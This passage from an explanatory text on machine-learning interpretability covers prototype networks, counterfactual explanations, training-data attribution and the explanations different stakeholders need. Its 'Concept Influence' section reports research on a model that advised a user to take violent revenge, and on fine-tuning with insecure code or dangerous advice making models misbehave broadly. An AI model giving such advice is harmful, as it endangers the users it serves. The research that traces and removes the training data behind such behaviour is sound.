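Developers can avoid part of this problem by building the comparison into the network. ProtoPNet, which Chaofan Chen and colleagues introduced in 2019, classifies a photograph of a bird by comparing patches of it with learned prototypes, such as the head of a particular species. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, describe how it works:

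1. An ordinary image network turns the photograph into a grid of activations, with one list of numbers for each patch.
2. The prototype layer measures the distance d between each patch and each prototype, and converts it into a similarity, log((d + 1)/(d + ε)), where ε is a tiny constant. The similarity is very high when d is close to 0 and only 0.69 when d is 1.
3. For each prototype, the network keeps the similarity of the best-matching patch.
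4. The last layer combines these similarities into a score for each species.

At the end of training, the developers replace each prototype with the activations of the closest patch from a training image of the same species. They can then show the user the two patches that matched. The network depends on this match because the prototype takes part in the computation, unlike a neighbour found afterwards.

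But the network calculates similarity between activations, and this may not match the similarity a user sees between pictures. Hoffmann and colleagues tested this by altering photographs that a ProtoPNet had classified correctly, changing the pixels too slightly for people to notice. The network then matched a prototype of a bird's head to the bird's stomach, with a higher similarity score than it had given the real head, and still classified the species correctly.

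The match can mislead even when nobody has tampered with the image. In a second experiment, the researchers heavily compressed the training images of 100 of the 200 species, as might happen if photographs came from different sources. When they later showed the network uncompressed photographs of those species, the similarities fell sharply, though the pictures looked almost the same to people. The network had learned to rely on traces of compression, which a user could not have known from seeing two matching bird heads.

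Hoffmann and colleagues recommend using prototypes with caution rather than abandoning them. They could make the networks more robust by training them on altered images, with some loss of accuracy. In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) gave a bird classifier prototypes taken from photographs of cars, and it still reached 85 per cent accuracy.

The review *This looks like what?* (2025) notes that even in ordinary use, some matching patches do not look alike to people, and that nobody can tell from a match whether colour or shape produced it. One remedy it suggests is to change the patch's colour and see whether the prototype still responds. This tells the user something more specific than "this looks like that", but each property someone thinks to test needs its own experiment.

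A network may also have fewer distinct prototypes than it seems to. According to *This Looks Distinctly Like That* (2026), prototypes tend to drift towards the most informative part of the image, so several end up matching the same patch. Penalties for overlap often fail to prevent this, because training prioritises accuracy. The paper argues for restricting the geometry of the prototypes instead. *OPAL* (2026) takes a related approach and applies two tests. A prototype is consistent if it matches the same part of the bird in different photographs of its species, and stable if it still does so after small changes to the image. These tests need photographs in which people have marked the parts, and only one of the paper's five collections has them. The tests alone would also not expose the compression problem, since a prototype could match every bird's head because of compression traces there.

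### The smallest change that flips the output

Instead of looking for a similar case among real people, one can invent one. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling people what would have had to be different for them to get another result. The calculation starts with the person's data x, a target output y′ and a measure of distance d, and looks for the altered input x′ that solves:

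min over x′, max over λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises outputs that miss the target, and the second penalises changes to the input. As in feature visualisation, the search changes only the input. It starts from a random x′, reduces the total step by step, and increases λ until the output is close enough to the target. Repeating the search from other starting points can produce different counterfactual inputs.

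In the earlier example of the bank that uses a weighted sum, the applicant had an income of 40 thousand, one missed payment and a score of −0.3, and she needed a score of 0. If we measure straight-line distance in thousands and payments, the smallest change that gets her there is to an income of 40.02 thousand and 0.63 missed payments. This answer is correct but useless, because missed payments come in whole numbers. With that restriction, the simplest options are the two from earlier, an income of 46 thousand or a clean payment record.

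Which change is smaller depends on how we scale the inputs. Suppose we divide each change by how much that input typically varies between applicants, and that missed payments typically vary by 1. If incomes typically vary by 20 thousand, the rise in income counts as 0.3 and the missed payment as 1, so the bank would tell her about her income. If incomes typically vary by 4 thousand, the same rise counts as 1.5, so the bank would tell her about the missed payment instead, even though the model is the same.

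Wachter and colleagues ran into both problems with a small network that predicts law students' grades from their race, entrance exam score and earlier grade average. The data recorded race as 0 or 1, but the first search produced values such as −0.65 and 2.02. When they allowed only 0 and 1, the counterfactual for one student raised her exam score from 30.5 to 31.2 and her grade average from 3.3 to 4.4. After they rescaled the inputs, the counterfactual for the same student raised her exam score to 33 and left her grade average unchanged. In another example, they replaced straight-line distance with the sum of the absolute changes, which tends to give explanations that change only one or two inputs.

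A gradient search is also not guaranteed to find the nearest counterfactual, and it works only for models and distances with usable gradients. *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions* (2019) translates the model and the distance into logical formulas and gives them to a solver. The user can add formulas that rule out implausible counterfactuals or require several different ones.

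For images, the smallest change that alters a classifier's output is often invisible. Wachter and colleagues point out that researchers already used nearly the same calculation to fool image classifiers with imperceptible changes, like those that moved the bird's head to its stomach. Such an image meets the definition of a counterfactual but explains nothing to a viewer. The altered input has to be realistic as well as close to the original, and in 2017 Wachter and colleagues did not think counterfactuals were yet reliable for images.

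### Changing the data and changing one's life

The applicant has many more options than these two. With a clean record, she could have got the loan on an income of only 30 thousand. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different counterfactuals, because a single one may involve something they cannot change. Giving several also limits the bank's power to choose what the applicant learns. A bank that gives only one can mention the missed payment and leave out that a modest pay rise would have been enough.

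If the bank's records wrongly show a missed payment, she can use the counterfactual to identify which entry to dispute. Wachter and colleagues see such checks as an important use of counterfactuals. If she did miss the payment, she cannot undo it and needs advice about something she can change. *Learning Recourse Costs from Pairwise Feature Comparisons* (2024) notes that counterfactuals amount to "actionable recourse" when they take into account which features people can alter.

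Even a feasible change may not have the predicted effect, because the calculation changes the model's input directly, while the person has to change her situation, which can change other inputs too. Suppose the bank uses the longer formula from earlier, with 0.15 × income − 0.125 × take-home pay in place of 0.05 × income. Her take-home pay is 32 thousand. If only her income changes, 42 thousand is enough, since 0.15 × 2 adds the 0.3 she needs. So she gets a pay rise of 2 thousand and applies again. Her take-home pay has also risen by 1.6 thousand, which lowers her score by 0.2, and the bank refuses her with a score of −0.2.

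Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats the inputs as independent. They argue that this is reasonable for finding errors in a record, where one entry can be wrong by itself, and that a causal model of people's lives is hard to build and harder to explain. This is a better argument for using counterfactuals to check data than for using them as advice. The advice also assumes that the bank will still be using the same model when the applicant reapplies.

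### Counterfactual text

A search for counterfactual text has to add, remove or replace words, because text can't be changed by a small amount the way an income can. Wachter and colleagues describe an early method by Martens and Provost that removes words from a web page until a classifier no longer labels the page as adult. *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (Calderon and Reichart, 2024), a survey of ways to interpret language models, also lists counterfactuals that change a concept instead of particular words. For example, one could rewrite a restaurant review's complaint about the food as praise, keep the comments on the service, and see whether the predicted rating changes.

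A rewrite can easily change the tone or length as well, and either might cause the new rating. When a model writes free text, somebody also has to decide which differences between two answers count as a different output.

Counterfactual text also shares the limits of any test that changes only the input. Replacing "Dallas" with "Oakland" in the prompt about state capitals can show that the answer depends on the city, but not whether the model works out the state first. Lindsey and colleagues had to change the activations to test that.

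### When the process does not matter

All these explanations leave out the process that connects the input to the output. For example, the counting and difference networks for exclusive-or have the same counterfactuals when the inputs are zeros and ones. Kasirzadeh objects more broadly that explaining Nora's rejection by her features, or by comparison with Aron, does not show her how the training data or the algorithm's design contributed to it, or why anyone should trust the prediction.

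Wachter and colleagues reply that people often want an explanation in order to act, and that they can act without understanding the model. They borrow an idea from the philosophy of knowledge, that a fact explains someone's belief when they would not hold the belief if the fact were false. In the same sense, the applicant's missed payment explains why the bank refused her, because the bank would have approved her without it. This explanation holds however the bank computes the score, and she can use it to dispute the record.

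Calderon and Reichart offer some indirect support. They used a language model to sort about 2,000 papers on interpreting language models and found that researchers outside language processing rarely used explanations of internal components. These researchers may seldom need such explanations, but they may also choose methods that are easy to use. Calderon and Reichart think convenient software is probably why these researchers favour LIME and SHAP.

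The defence works best when the question is about one case and one change. "You would have got the loan with an income of 46 thousand" fully answers whether a pay rise would have helped. But the applicant can't work out from it that with the same income and a second missed payment she would have scored −0.8. The bank could give her another counterfactual for that and for each further question, or it could give her the three parameters.

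## Tracing an output to the training examples behind it

The applicant could work out any score from the three parameters, but not why the weights are 0.05 and −0.8. Training adjusted them to fit the bank's records of past borrowers. If some of those borrowers had been missing from the records, the weights might have been different and she might have got her loan.

This kind of explanation identifies the training examples that affected the output. It relies on a counterfactual about the training data rather than the applicant's data: how the output would have changed if the developers had retrained the network without one example. For a weighted sum and a few hundred borrowers, the bank could refit the model once for each borrower, leaving that borrower out. Retraining a large language model once for each of its documents would take too much computation, so researchers have to estimate the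 change.

### Text that matches the output

A training example can resemble an output without having caused it. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes contributive attribution, which examines how training data shaped a model's behaviour, from corroborative attribution, which finds sources that support what the model wrote.

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) searches trillions of training tokens for the longest stretches of a model's output that appear there word for word. It then ranks the documents containing them using BM25, a keyword search formula that counts shared words and gives rare ones more weight.

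Because the tool relies on exact matches, small edits can hide a source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code with renamed variables and functions. The tool did well on snippets of seven tokens, which rarely contain a changed name. In snippets of more than 15 tokens, the new names broke the match into short fragments that many documents share, and the tool ranked the true source much lower than a rival method did.

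Even an exact match between an output and a training document is weak evidence that the document influenced the output. If thousands of documents contain the sentence "Paris is the capital of France", the model would probably have written it without any particular one of them. Conversely, a page from which the model learned to solve a type of equation may share no phrase with the solution the model writes.

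### Leaving out one number

Suppose we fit a single number, θ, to the data 1, 2 and 6 by minimizing the average of the squared errors (θ − value)². The best fit is the mean, 3, and we want to know how much it depends on the 6.

Influence functions estimate this without refitting. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang adapted them to neural networks in 2017. The idea is to imagine reducing an example's weight very slightly, work out how fast the fit begins to move, and assume that it keeps moving at that rate until the example is gone. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give a full derivation, which comes down to four steps:

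1. At the best fit, the examples' pulls on θ balance. Each pull is a gradient, ∇L, the rate at which that example's loss changes with θ. Here the gradients are 2 × (3 − 1) = 4, 2 × (3 − 2) = 2 and 2 × (3 − 6) = −6, which add up to 0.
2. Removing the 6 takes its gradient out of the average. This leaves an imbalance of 6/3 = 2.
3. θ has to move until the pulls balance again. How far it moves depends on the curvature H, which is how much the average gradient changes when θ changes by 1. Here H is 2, so θ falls by 1, from 3 to 2.
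4. Multiplying this shift by the gradient of the loss on a query, the output we want to explain, gives the change in that loss.

Written as a formula, the estimate is:

change in query loss ≈ 1/n × ∇L(query)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(training example)

In a network, each gradient is a list with one number per parameter, and H (the Hessian) is a table with a row and a column for every parameter. The training example's gradient shows how it pulled on each parameter. The inverse, H⁻¹, converts these pulls into movements, and the same pull moves the parameters less where the rest of the data hold them firmly. The query's gradient determines whether the movement affects this output. Researchers usually drop the factor 1/n because it does not affect the ranking of examples. A positive score means that removing the example would increase the query's loss, so the example supported the output.

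When we refit to 1 and 2, we get 1.5 instead of the predicted 2. The formula uses the curvature from all three examples, but a third of that curvature came from the 6. Removing the 6 lowers the curvature, so θ moves further than predicted.

Here are the estimates for each example when the query is a new value of 4. The loss on the query is 1 before any example is removed.

| Example removed | Predicted fit | Actual fit | Predicted change in query loss | Actual change |
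|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.67 | 4 | −1.33 | −1 |
| 2 | 3.33 | 3.5 | −0.67 | −0.75 |
| 6 | 2 | 1.5 | +2 | +5.25 |

The formula ranks the three examples correctly but underestimates the effect of each. Its error shrinks as the data grow. For the mean of n numbers, it predicts (n − 1)/n of the true shift, which is two-thirds for three numbers and 99.9 per cent for a thousand.

### What goes wrong in a network

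More data does not solve the other problems. The derivation assumes that training has reached the lowest point of the loss, where the pulls balance. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that developers rarely train networks that far.

It also assumes that the loss curves upwards in every direction, since otherwise H has no usable inverse. The loan formula with both income and take-home pay breaks this assumption, because different pairs of weights fit the bank's data equally well. The curvature is zero in the direction from one of these pairs to another, so inverting H would mean dividing by zero. Networks have many such flat directions, including those that come from rescaling ReLU units.

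The usual remedy, known as damping, is to add a small amount of curvature in every direction. This makes the calculation possible but changes what it estimates. The result is closer to where the parameters would settle if we started from the trained network and changed the weight of one example, with a penalty for any other departure from the network's current outputs and parameters. That is worth knowing, but it isn't what would have happened if the developers had retrained the network from scratch without the example.

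Size is the most obvious obstacle. For a model with 8 billion parameters, H would have 64 billion billion entries.

### Cheaper versions of the formula

The simplest approximation, gradient similarity, leaves out the curvature and compares the two gradients directly. This treats the loss as equally curved in every direction in parameter space. Gradient similarity did best on Hanawa and colleagues' class test.

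*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) introduces a more elaborate version called TrackStar. It divides each entry of a gradient by that entry's typical size, then compresses the gradient into 65,536 numbers by taking random combinations of its entries, which roughly preserves the similarities between gradients. Next it reduces the weight of patterns that many gradients share, such as those produced by the wording of the question. Finally it scales every gradient to the same length before comparing them, because long, irrelevant documents often have large gradients and would otherwise fill the top of the ranking. Even compressed, the gradients of the 365 million passages in C4, a collection of web text, took up 87 terabytes.

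K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) keeps more of H. It treats the layers as independent. Within a layer, the gradient of a weight is the activation entering it multiplied by the loss's sensitivity to the receiving unit. K-FAC assumes that these two factors vary independently, so it can replace the layer's full table of curvature with two smaller ones. For a weight matrix with 768 rows and columns, this reduces the number of entries from about 348 billion to about 1.2 million. A variant called EK-FAC adds a correction that requires another pass through the training data.

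### Retraining on subsets, or following the training run

Another approach, which doesn't need the formula, is to train many models on random subsets of the data, then fit a simple statistical model to predict the output based on which examples each model was trained on. Chang and colleagues count this approach among the most successful, but it isn't practical for the main training of a large language model, which is expensive to do even once.

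Retraining on subsets is still useful for testing less compute-intensive methods on small models. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes several tests, including the linear datamodeling score, which measures how well a method predicts the outputs of models retrained on random subsets. The prediction for each subset is the sum of its examples' scores. Predictions are usually judged by the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings, so the formula would get a perfect result on our three numbers despite its errors.

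Other methods follow the training run instead of looking only at its end. They start from the moment when an example changed the parameters and calculate how much of that change survived:

effect ≈ η × ∇L(query)ᵀ × (I − ηH) × … × (I − ηH) × ∇L(training example)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves any list of numbers it multiplies unchanged. There is one bracket for each later step, using the values of η and H at that step. In the fit to three numbers, H is always 2. With a learning rate of 0.1, each step over all the data leaves 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 80 per cent of an earlier disturbance, so about 11 per cent remains after ten steps.

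Trajectory-based methods don't require training to have finished, but they have to follow the real training procedure. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, point out that most of these methods assume plain gradient descent, whereas developers usually train with AdamW, which uses past gradients to adjust the step for each parameter. They corrected the formula for AdamW and compared its predictions with the results of retraining the model with one example left out of one update.

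For GPT-2, the rank correlation rose from 0.48 to 0.84 at the lowest learning rate tested. For the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, it rose from 0.33 to 0.67 at the lowest rate, but only from 0.16 to 0.28 at the highest. The estimates also got worse as more training followed the update. These were short runs of additional training, so the results provide little evidence about a document used early in months of training.

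### Facts and procedures

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, were the first to apply the formula to language models with at least 810 million parameters, using EK-FAC. They checked their estimates against the answer to the question about staying close to the trained network, not against full retraining. They warned that their models were smaller than the one behind the assistant whose answers they were tracing, and that the patterns varied significantly with size. Later papers cite them for finding that larger models seemed to draw on text more abstractly related to the output, but also that much of the signal came from surface features of the text.

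In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used the same method to study whether models look up answers or work them out. For each of two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, they ranked 5 million training documents by their influence on 40 answers to factual questions and 40 solutions to simple mathematical problems, such as finding the slope of a line between two points.

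The answer appeared in a question's 500 most influential documents for 55 per cent of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30 per cent with the larger one. For the mathematical problems, it appeared for 7 per cent with the smaller model and none with the larger. The influential documents for these problems instead included documents that demonstrate a method, such as a JavaScript function that calculates a slope. For the larger model, such code or mathematics was among the top 100 documents for all 20 slope problems. A document that helped with one slope problem also tended to help with the others, while different factual questions mostly depended on different documents.

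This suggests that the models had learned procedures they could apply to new numbers. However, ranking all the training data for one question would have taken about as much computation as the original training, so Ruis and colleagues used a sample. The sample might have missed rare documents with the exact solutions that the models relied on. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic problems, they found answers to individual steps in the sample, but the documents containing them were not among the most influential.

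They also studied only the main stage of training, not the later stage that taught the models to follow instructions. In a separate test on instruction-type training data, they removed the documents with the highest influence and retrained the smaller model. Its accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number of documents at random, so the scores did identify some real causes.

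### When keyword search wins

Chang and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on C4 and searched all 365 million passages, rather than a sample, for the sources of 5,415 facts, such as the country where Carleton College is located.

BM25 was much better than TrackStar at finding passages that state the fact. It put at least one in its top ten for 84.5 per cent of facts, compared with 51.5 per cent for TrackStar. But when the researchers gave the finished model one more training step on a retrieved passage, TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 2.11 percentage points, compared with 0.83 points for BM25's.

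Some of TrackStar's results are plausible influences on the model's answer even though they don't support it. For the answer that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, TrackStar returned a passage about a political scientist whose first name is also Alemayehu. The model may have guessed the city from the name. Other results look like errors, such as a podcast about comics and video games returned for the answer that Cadillac originated in Detroit.

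Chang and colleagues conclude that the documents that state a fact can be quite different from those that influence the model. This is plausible, but they measure a passage's influence by the effect of one more training step on it, which favours TrackStar. To a first approximation, that effect depends on the similarity between the passage's gradient and the query's, which is close to what TrackStar calculates. Their test also measures what the finished model would learn next, and a passage that taught it a common fact early in training may have little left to add.

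Tracing a wrong answer to training examples can help developers find the cause of the error. In one case, a model placed Victoria Park in the United Kingdom when the expected answer was Australia. The top-ranked training passage described a Victoria Park in London, so the fault was in the question, which did not specify which park it meant.

### Removing a property and training again

Sindlinger and colleagues wanted a test in which they knew what the model had learned from. They trained one model on the full training data and another with every sentence that had a certain property removed. They then chose queries that only the first model got right and checked whether influence scores identified the removed sentences. They used GPT-2-type models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens.

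The properties were four grammatical patterns and a set of facts. Each query came with a wrong version, such as "The boy hurt herself" for "The boy hurt himself". Subtracting a training sentence's influence on the wrong version from its influence on the right one cancels out much of the influence due to what the two versions have in common.

The table gives the share of the ten highest-scoring sentences that have the property, for the largest models and the best of three methods (gradient similarity, TrackStar and K-FAC).

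| Property | Best influence method | BM25 on the same task |
|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 86% | Lower |
| "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?" | Up to 51% | About the same |
| "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore" | Up to 51% | Lower |
| "The boy hurt himself", not "herself" | 30% | 100% |
| Facts, public-domain and openly licensed text | 35% | Lower |
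| Facts, Wikipedia | 26% | Lower |

Many of the other sentences were more loosely relevant. "The boy hurt his knee", for example, could help a model learn that "boy" goes with "himself". For facts in Wikipedia, only 19 per cent of K-FAC's top sentences mentioned both parts of the fact, such as Paris and France, while 66 per cent mentioned just one. About a fifth were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to the scaling of gradients to equal length, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text.

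K-FAC was the best method for all four grammatical patterns, TrackStar was the best for facts, and gradient similarity was always the weakest. Keyword search was at a disadvantage on facts because subtracting the score for "Paris is in Germany" from the score for "Paris is in France" reduces it to a search for "France". It did substantially better without the subtraction. The influence methods needed the subtraction for the patterns with "anymore" and "himself", but someone investigating a real output may not have a matching wrong version to subtract.

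The facts were also harder to isolate. Removing the sentences that supported them lowered accuracy on Wikipedia facts only from 20.5 to 17.3 per cent, and there were only 261 facts that one model got right and the other got wrong. The model had apparently learned or guessed many of the rest from other text. Sindlinger and colleagues trained each model only once, and their models are tiny by current standards.

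### One fact in fifty documents

Removing a single example can leave an output unchanged even when the output depends on the information in that example. If fifty documents state the same fact, a model trained without one of them will still reproduce it, but a model trained without any of them may not.

Adding up the individual effects doesn't solve this. The mean of 1, 2, 6 and 6 is 3.75. Removing either 6 lowers it by 0.75, but removing both lowers it by 2.25, more than the 1.5 you get by adding the two individual effects. These are exact results from refitting, so a better approximation of the formula would not help. Matlin and colleagues also warn that the sum of document scores is not the effect of the group.

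Yu and colleagues tested the effect of repetition by teaching invented facts to a language model with 4 billion parameters, so that they knew every document that supported each fact. With one document per fact, EK-FAC found the right document 70 per cent of the time. With fifty, only 45 per cent of its fifty top-ranked documents were the right ones. The score of TRAK (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023), which also compresses gradients, fell from about 90 per cent to below 10 per cent. Adding irrelevant documents with the same wording as the questions reduced TRAK's score to almost zero.

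Part of this drop may reflect a real fall in influence, since each document matters less when there are fifty of them. But Yu and colleagues also found a flaw in the scores. The usual loss for a token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives it. Its gradient contains the factor 1 − p, so a token the model predicts with 99 per cent confidence contributes very little, even if it is the token that states the fact. Averaging over the whole document then dilutes that contribution further.

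To fix the problem, they use −log(p/(1 − p)) as the loss, which removes this factor, and count only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one setting with fifty documents per fact and misleading wording, these two changes raised the share of the right documents that the simplest gradient method found from 1 per cent to 100 per cent. The new loss also helped on a benchmark of real facts. When the researchers removed the documents that EK-FAC ranked highest with this loss and retrained the model, its accuracy fell by 46 per cent, compared with 30 per cent when they used the original scores.

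Documents can be the wrong unit for other reasons. Matlin and colleagues describe an attempt by Coalson and others to make a small language model less toxic. Removing the 10 per cent of documents with the most influence on toxic outputs reduced toxicity by at most 10 per cent. Using a refined score to choose about 2 per cent of *tokens* and suppressing those during training reduced it by a factor of four to ten. Many of the documents had high scores because of common words or a few odd tokens in otherwise harmless text.

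### Different runs and different methods

Training a network twice on the same data usually gives two different networks, because the starting parameters and the order of the examples are random. This variation can easily hide the effect of leaving out one example. Influence can be defined instead as the average effect over many training runs, which makes the question clear but takes even more computation to answer. Yu and colleagues averaged over eight runs for their retraining test.

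The ranking of training examples also depends on the method. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven language models and five tasks. Agreement on how to rank the training data was moderate among methods of the same type, such as those based on gradients, but low between methods based on gradients, activations and shared words. Schoenegger and Roth think the types capture different kinds of influence, and that a complete picture may require several methods. A developer who names "the most influential documents" therefore has to specify the method, because another would probably produce a different list.

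### Tracing a trait instead of a sentence

Influence functions can select training examples that match incidental details in the query rather than the behaviour being explained. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that advised a user to take violent revenge, in a reply that also mentioned identity checks, privacy and freedom of speech. Influence functions traced the reply to training data on subjects such as legal terms and tax relief, which fit those details but not the violence.

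Kowal and colleagues therefore replaced the loss on the query with the activation of a concept:

score = ∇f(query)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(training example)

Here f is the strength of a chosen direction in the model's activations, such as one that represents "evil". For the same reply, the new score pointed to data about historical oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

To test whether these data mattered, the researchers fine-tuned models on datasets in which half the examples were bad, such as insecure code or dangerous medical advice. Such training can also make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. They then removed the highest-scoring examples, retrained the model and had another language model rate its answers. In every dataset, removing the examples chosen by concept influence reduced the bad behaviour more than removing those chosen by ordinary influence functions. Training on only the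 highest-scoring 10 to 20 per cent of examples could make a model behave worse than training on the whole dataset.

The calculation takes about 20 minutes for 1,000 examples, no faster than the original. Kowal and colleagues also tried a shortcut that took less than a minute. It measures only how strongly each training example activates the concept and ignores how the example changes the parameters, so it is another similarity search. The shortcut gave the best results of all the methods on a real collection of conversations, but it sometimes failed completely when the training data were very different from the behaviour, as with mathematical mistakes that made a model more "evil".

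Concept influence also requires someone to choose the concept and find a direction that represents it. If the direction represents something slightly different, the scores will measure influence on that instead. The scores explain why the trait was active in the reply about revenge, but not why the model recommended a weapon in particular.

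## Which explanations help developers and users

A developer who finds the training examples that taught a model to recommend violent revenge can remove them and retrain the model. A user who received the recommendation can't do that, and would gain more from knowing that the model gives bad advice about conflicts. Some researchers have tried to work out in advance who needs which explanation. Others have tested explanations on people, often with worse results than the theory would suggest.

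### Six roles around one system

Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, define six roles that people can have in relation to a system:

| Role | At the bank | What they want |
|---|---|---|
| Creators | The developers of the risk score and the firm that owns it | To improve the system |
| Operators | Staff who enter applications and pass on the result | To enter the right data and answer questions about the output |
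| Executors | Senior staff who decide how the bank uses the score | To make good decisions |
| Decision-subjects | The applicant | To understand, challenge or change the decision |
| Data-subjects | Past borrowers whose records trained the system | To know how their data affect it |
| Examiners | Regulators and ombudsmen | To test, audit or investigate the system |

Operators and executors are what most people would call users. One person can have several roles. For example, someone who plans a drive with a phone app enters the destination, chooses the route and is affected by the result. Tomsett and colleagues debated who the executor is when a system recommends a medical treatment, because the doctor is responsible for the decision but the patient has the final say.

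People in different roles may also want conflicting things from an explanation. The applicant would like to know how to lower her risk score, but the bank may prefer not to tell her because it worries that applicants who know this will game the system.

### What, why, how and where

Zednik adopts these roles and asks what people in each need to know. He borrows a scheme from David Marr, who argued in 1982 that fully explaining an information-processing system means answering questions at three levels. Marr illustrated the differences between the levels with examples such as a supermarket till.

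At the computational level, we ask *what* the till does and *why*. It adds, because adding is the right way to combine prices. At the algorithmic level, we ask *how* it adds, which might be digit by digit from the right. At the implementational level, we ask *where* this happens, for instance in which chips.

In the loan example, operators mostly ask "what" questions, such as what format a date of birth should have and which output to pass on. Executors, examiners and applicants mostly ask "why" questions, which Zednik interprets as requests to relate the system's numbers to things in the world. An executor who sees a risk value of 0.794 has to know that it stands for a high risk of default. An examiner wants to know whether the value is high because the applicant was born abroad.

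Zednik concludes that making a system transparent to these people means "looking out" at the world in which it learned and works, rather than looking inside it. They need to know about incomes, debts and places of birth, and how the network connects these with repayment.

This account is convincing about what most people need to hear, but less convincing about how anyone finds it out. A soldier can use the explanation "the network relies on the clouds" without knowing anything about networks, because it is a fact about photographs of tanks. But someone first has to establish that the network relies on the clouds and not on the tanks. If a heatmap doesn't show which it relies on, that person may have to examine the network's internal workings.

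Zednik also points out exceptions to the scheme. "Where" questions usually concern engineers who choose or repair hardware. But after a fatal accident with a self-driving car, investigators may need to know which component holds the data from the last few moments. People may also want to know which country a company stores their data in, because laws differ between countries.

### Parts a developer can change

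It is mainly developers who need to look inside a network, because they have to change what it does. Suppose the bank with the small loan network decides to refuse applicants after three missed payments instead of four. A developer who knows that unit B handles missed payments can change its bias from −3 to −2 without changing how the network treats debts. Knowing only that missed payments count against applicants would not tell her which number to change.

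Zednik's example comes from Bau and colleagues (2018), who studied a network that generates realistic pictures of churches. They looked for units that respond reliably to one feature, such as trees, and that few other units duplicate. When they switched off the units for trees, the trees disappeared from the pictures without reducing picture quality. They then improved the network by switching off units that produced visual flaws.

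Some explanations of a network's internals don't help a developer change it. Hupkes and colleagues (2018) studied how networks evaluate expressions such as (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)) from left to right. After reading the 3, a network that works out the inner brackets first should represent −1, while one that keeps a running total and flips the signs as it goes should represent 6, because 5 − 2 + 3 = 6. The researchers trained probes on the hidden activations and found that the networks behaved more as if they kept a running total. This answers a "how" question, but Zednik notes that it isn't clear how anyone could use the probes to modify the network.

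### Different people in the same role

People in the same role can differ in what they already know. Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, point out that doctors and patients can both count as users of a model's output, or as people who make a decision with it, but are likely to need different explanations. An auditor may want the same fine detail as a developer but lack the same training. Needs also change as people get used to a system. Zednik recognises such individual differences but sets them aside.

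Suresh and colleagues propose describing people by what they know instead. They distinguish formal knowledge (such as the mathematics of training), instrumental knowledge (such as skill with a software toolkit) and personal knowledge from experience. Each kind can concern machine learning, the subject of the data or the wider setting. A doctor may have no formal knowledge of machine learning but plenty of experience with other medical devices that sometimes give wrong results, which is good preparation for using a model that also makes mistakes.

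Which explanations help also depends on the stage of a project. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020), a study of industry practitioners, divides them into model builders, breakers and consumers, and reports that their tasks depend on whether they are planning a model, building it or putting it to use.

Several papers recommend methods for each group. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) recommends circuits and sparse autoencoders for developers, and counterfactuals for operators, auditors and the people a decision affects. *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (Preece, Harborne and colleagues, 2018) recommends examples for users, because experts in a subject have traditionally favoured them. It also warns that a heatmap can make a system look alien if it highlights nothing meaningful, and can just confirm what the viewer already believed if it highlights something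 plausible.

These recommendations don't always agree. Tomsett and colleagues suggest LIME, which scores the parts of an input, for operators, but Dhar and colleagues' table lists methods of this type as best for developers and auditors. Both choices sound reasonable, but neither paper tests its choice on people.

### Data scientists who trusted the plots

Even developers, for whom explanation tools ought to work best, can find explanations difficult to use. The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s applied written rules, so they could print a complete record of their steps. Preece and colleagues recall that developers often found these records hard to interpret, and that subject experts did not recognise the reasoning as anything like their own.

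In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) examined how data scientists use SHAP and a package for generalised additive models. These models resemble the loan score with three parameters, except that each input has a curve instead of a single weight. The researchers observed 11 data scientists using the tools to look for common problems in building and evaluating models, and surveyed 197 more. The data scientists trusted the tools too much and misused them, and few could accurately describe what the plots showed.

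An additive model's curves are the model itself, so an unfaithful explanation can't be why people misread them. Readers can make mistakes even with an exact explanation, as when the price formula made people worse at spotting absurd prices. Kaur et al. (2024) cite several studies in which both practitioners and laypeople misjudged data and models despite having such tools.

*From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021), a smaller study, had more encouraging results. Ten practitioners used a tool based on the weight of evidence, which measures how strongly an observation favours one conclusion over another. Most answered the questions successfully but struggled with background concepts such as prior probabilities, meaning how common each class is to begin with.

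This gap is serious because evidence means little without the prior. Suppose one in 1,000 payments is fraudulent, and a detail is ten times as common in fraudulent payments as in honest ones. A payment with that detail still has only about a 1 per cent chance of being fraudulent. The paper argues that every explanation tool should come with a well-designed tutorial, even for experienced practitioners. The study had no comparison group, so we can't tell how well the ten would have done without the tool.

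### Explanations that led to a repair

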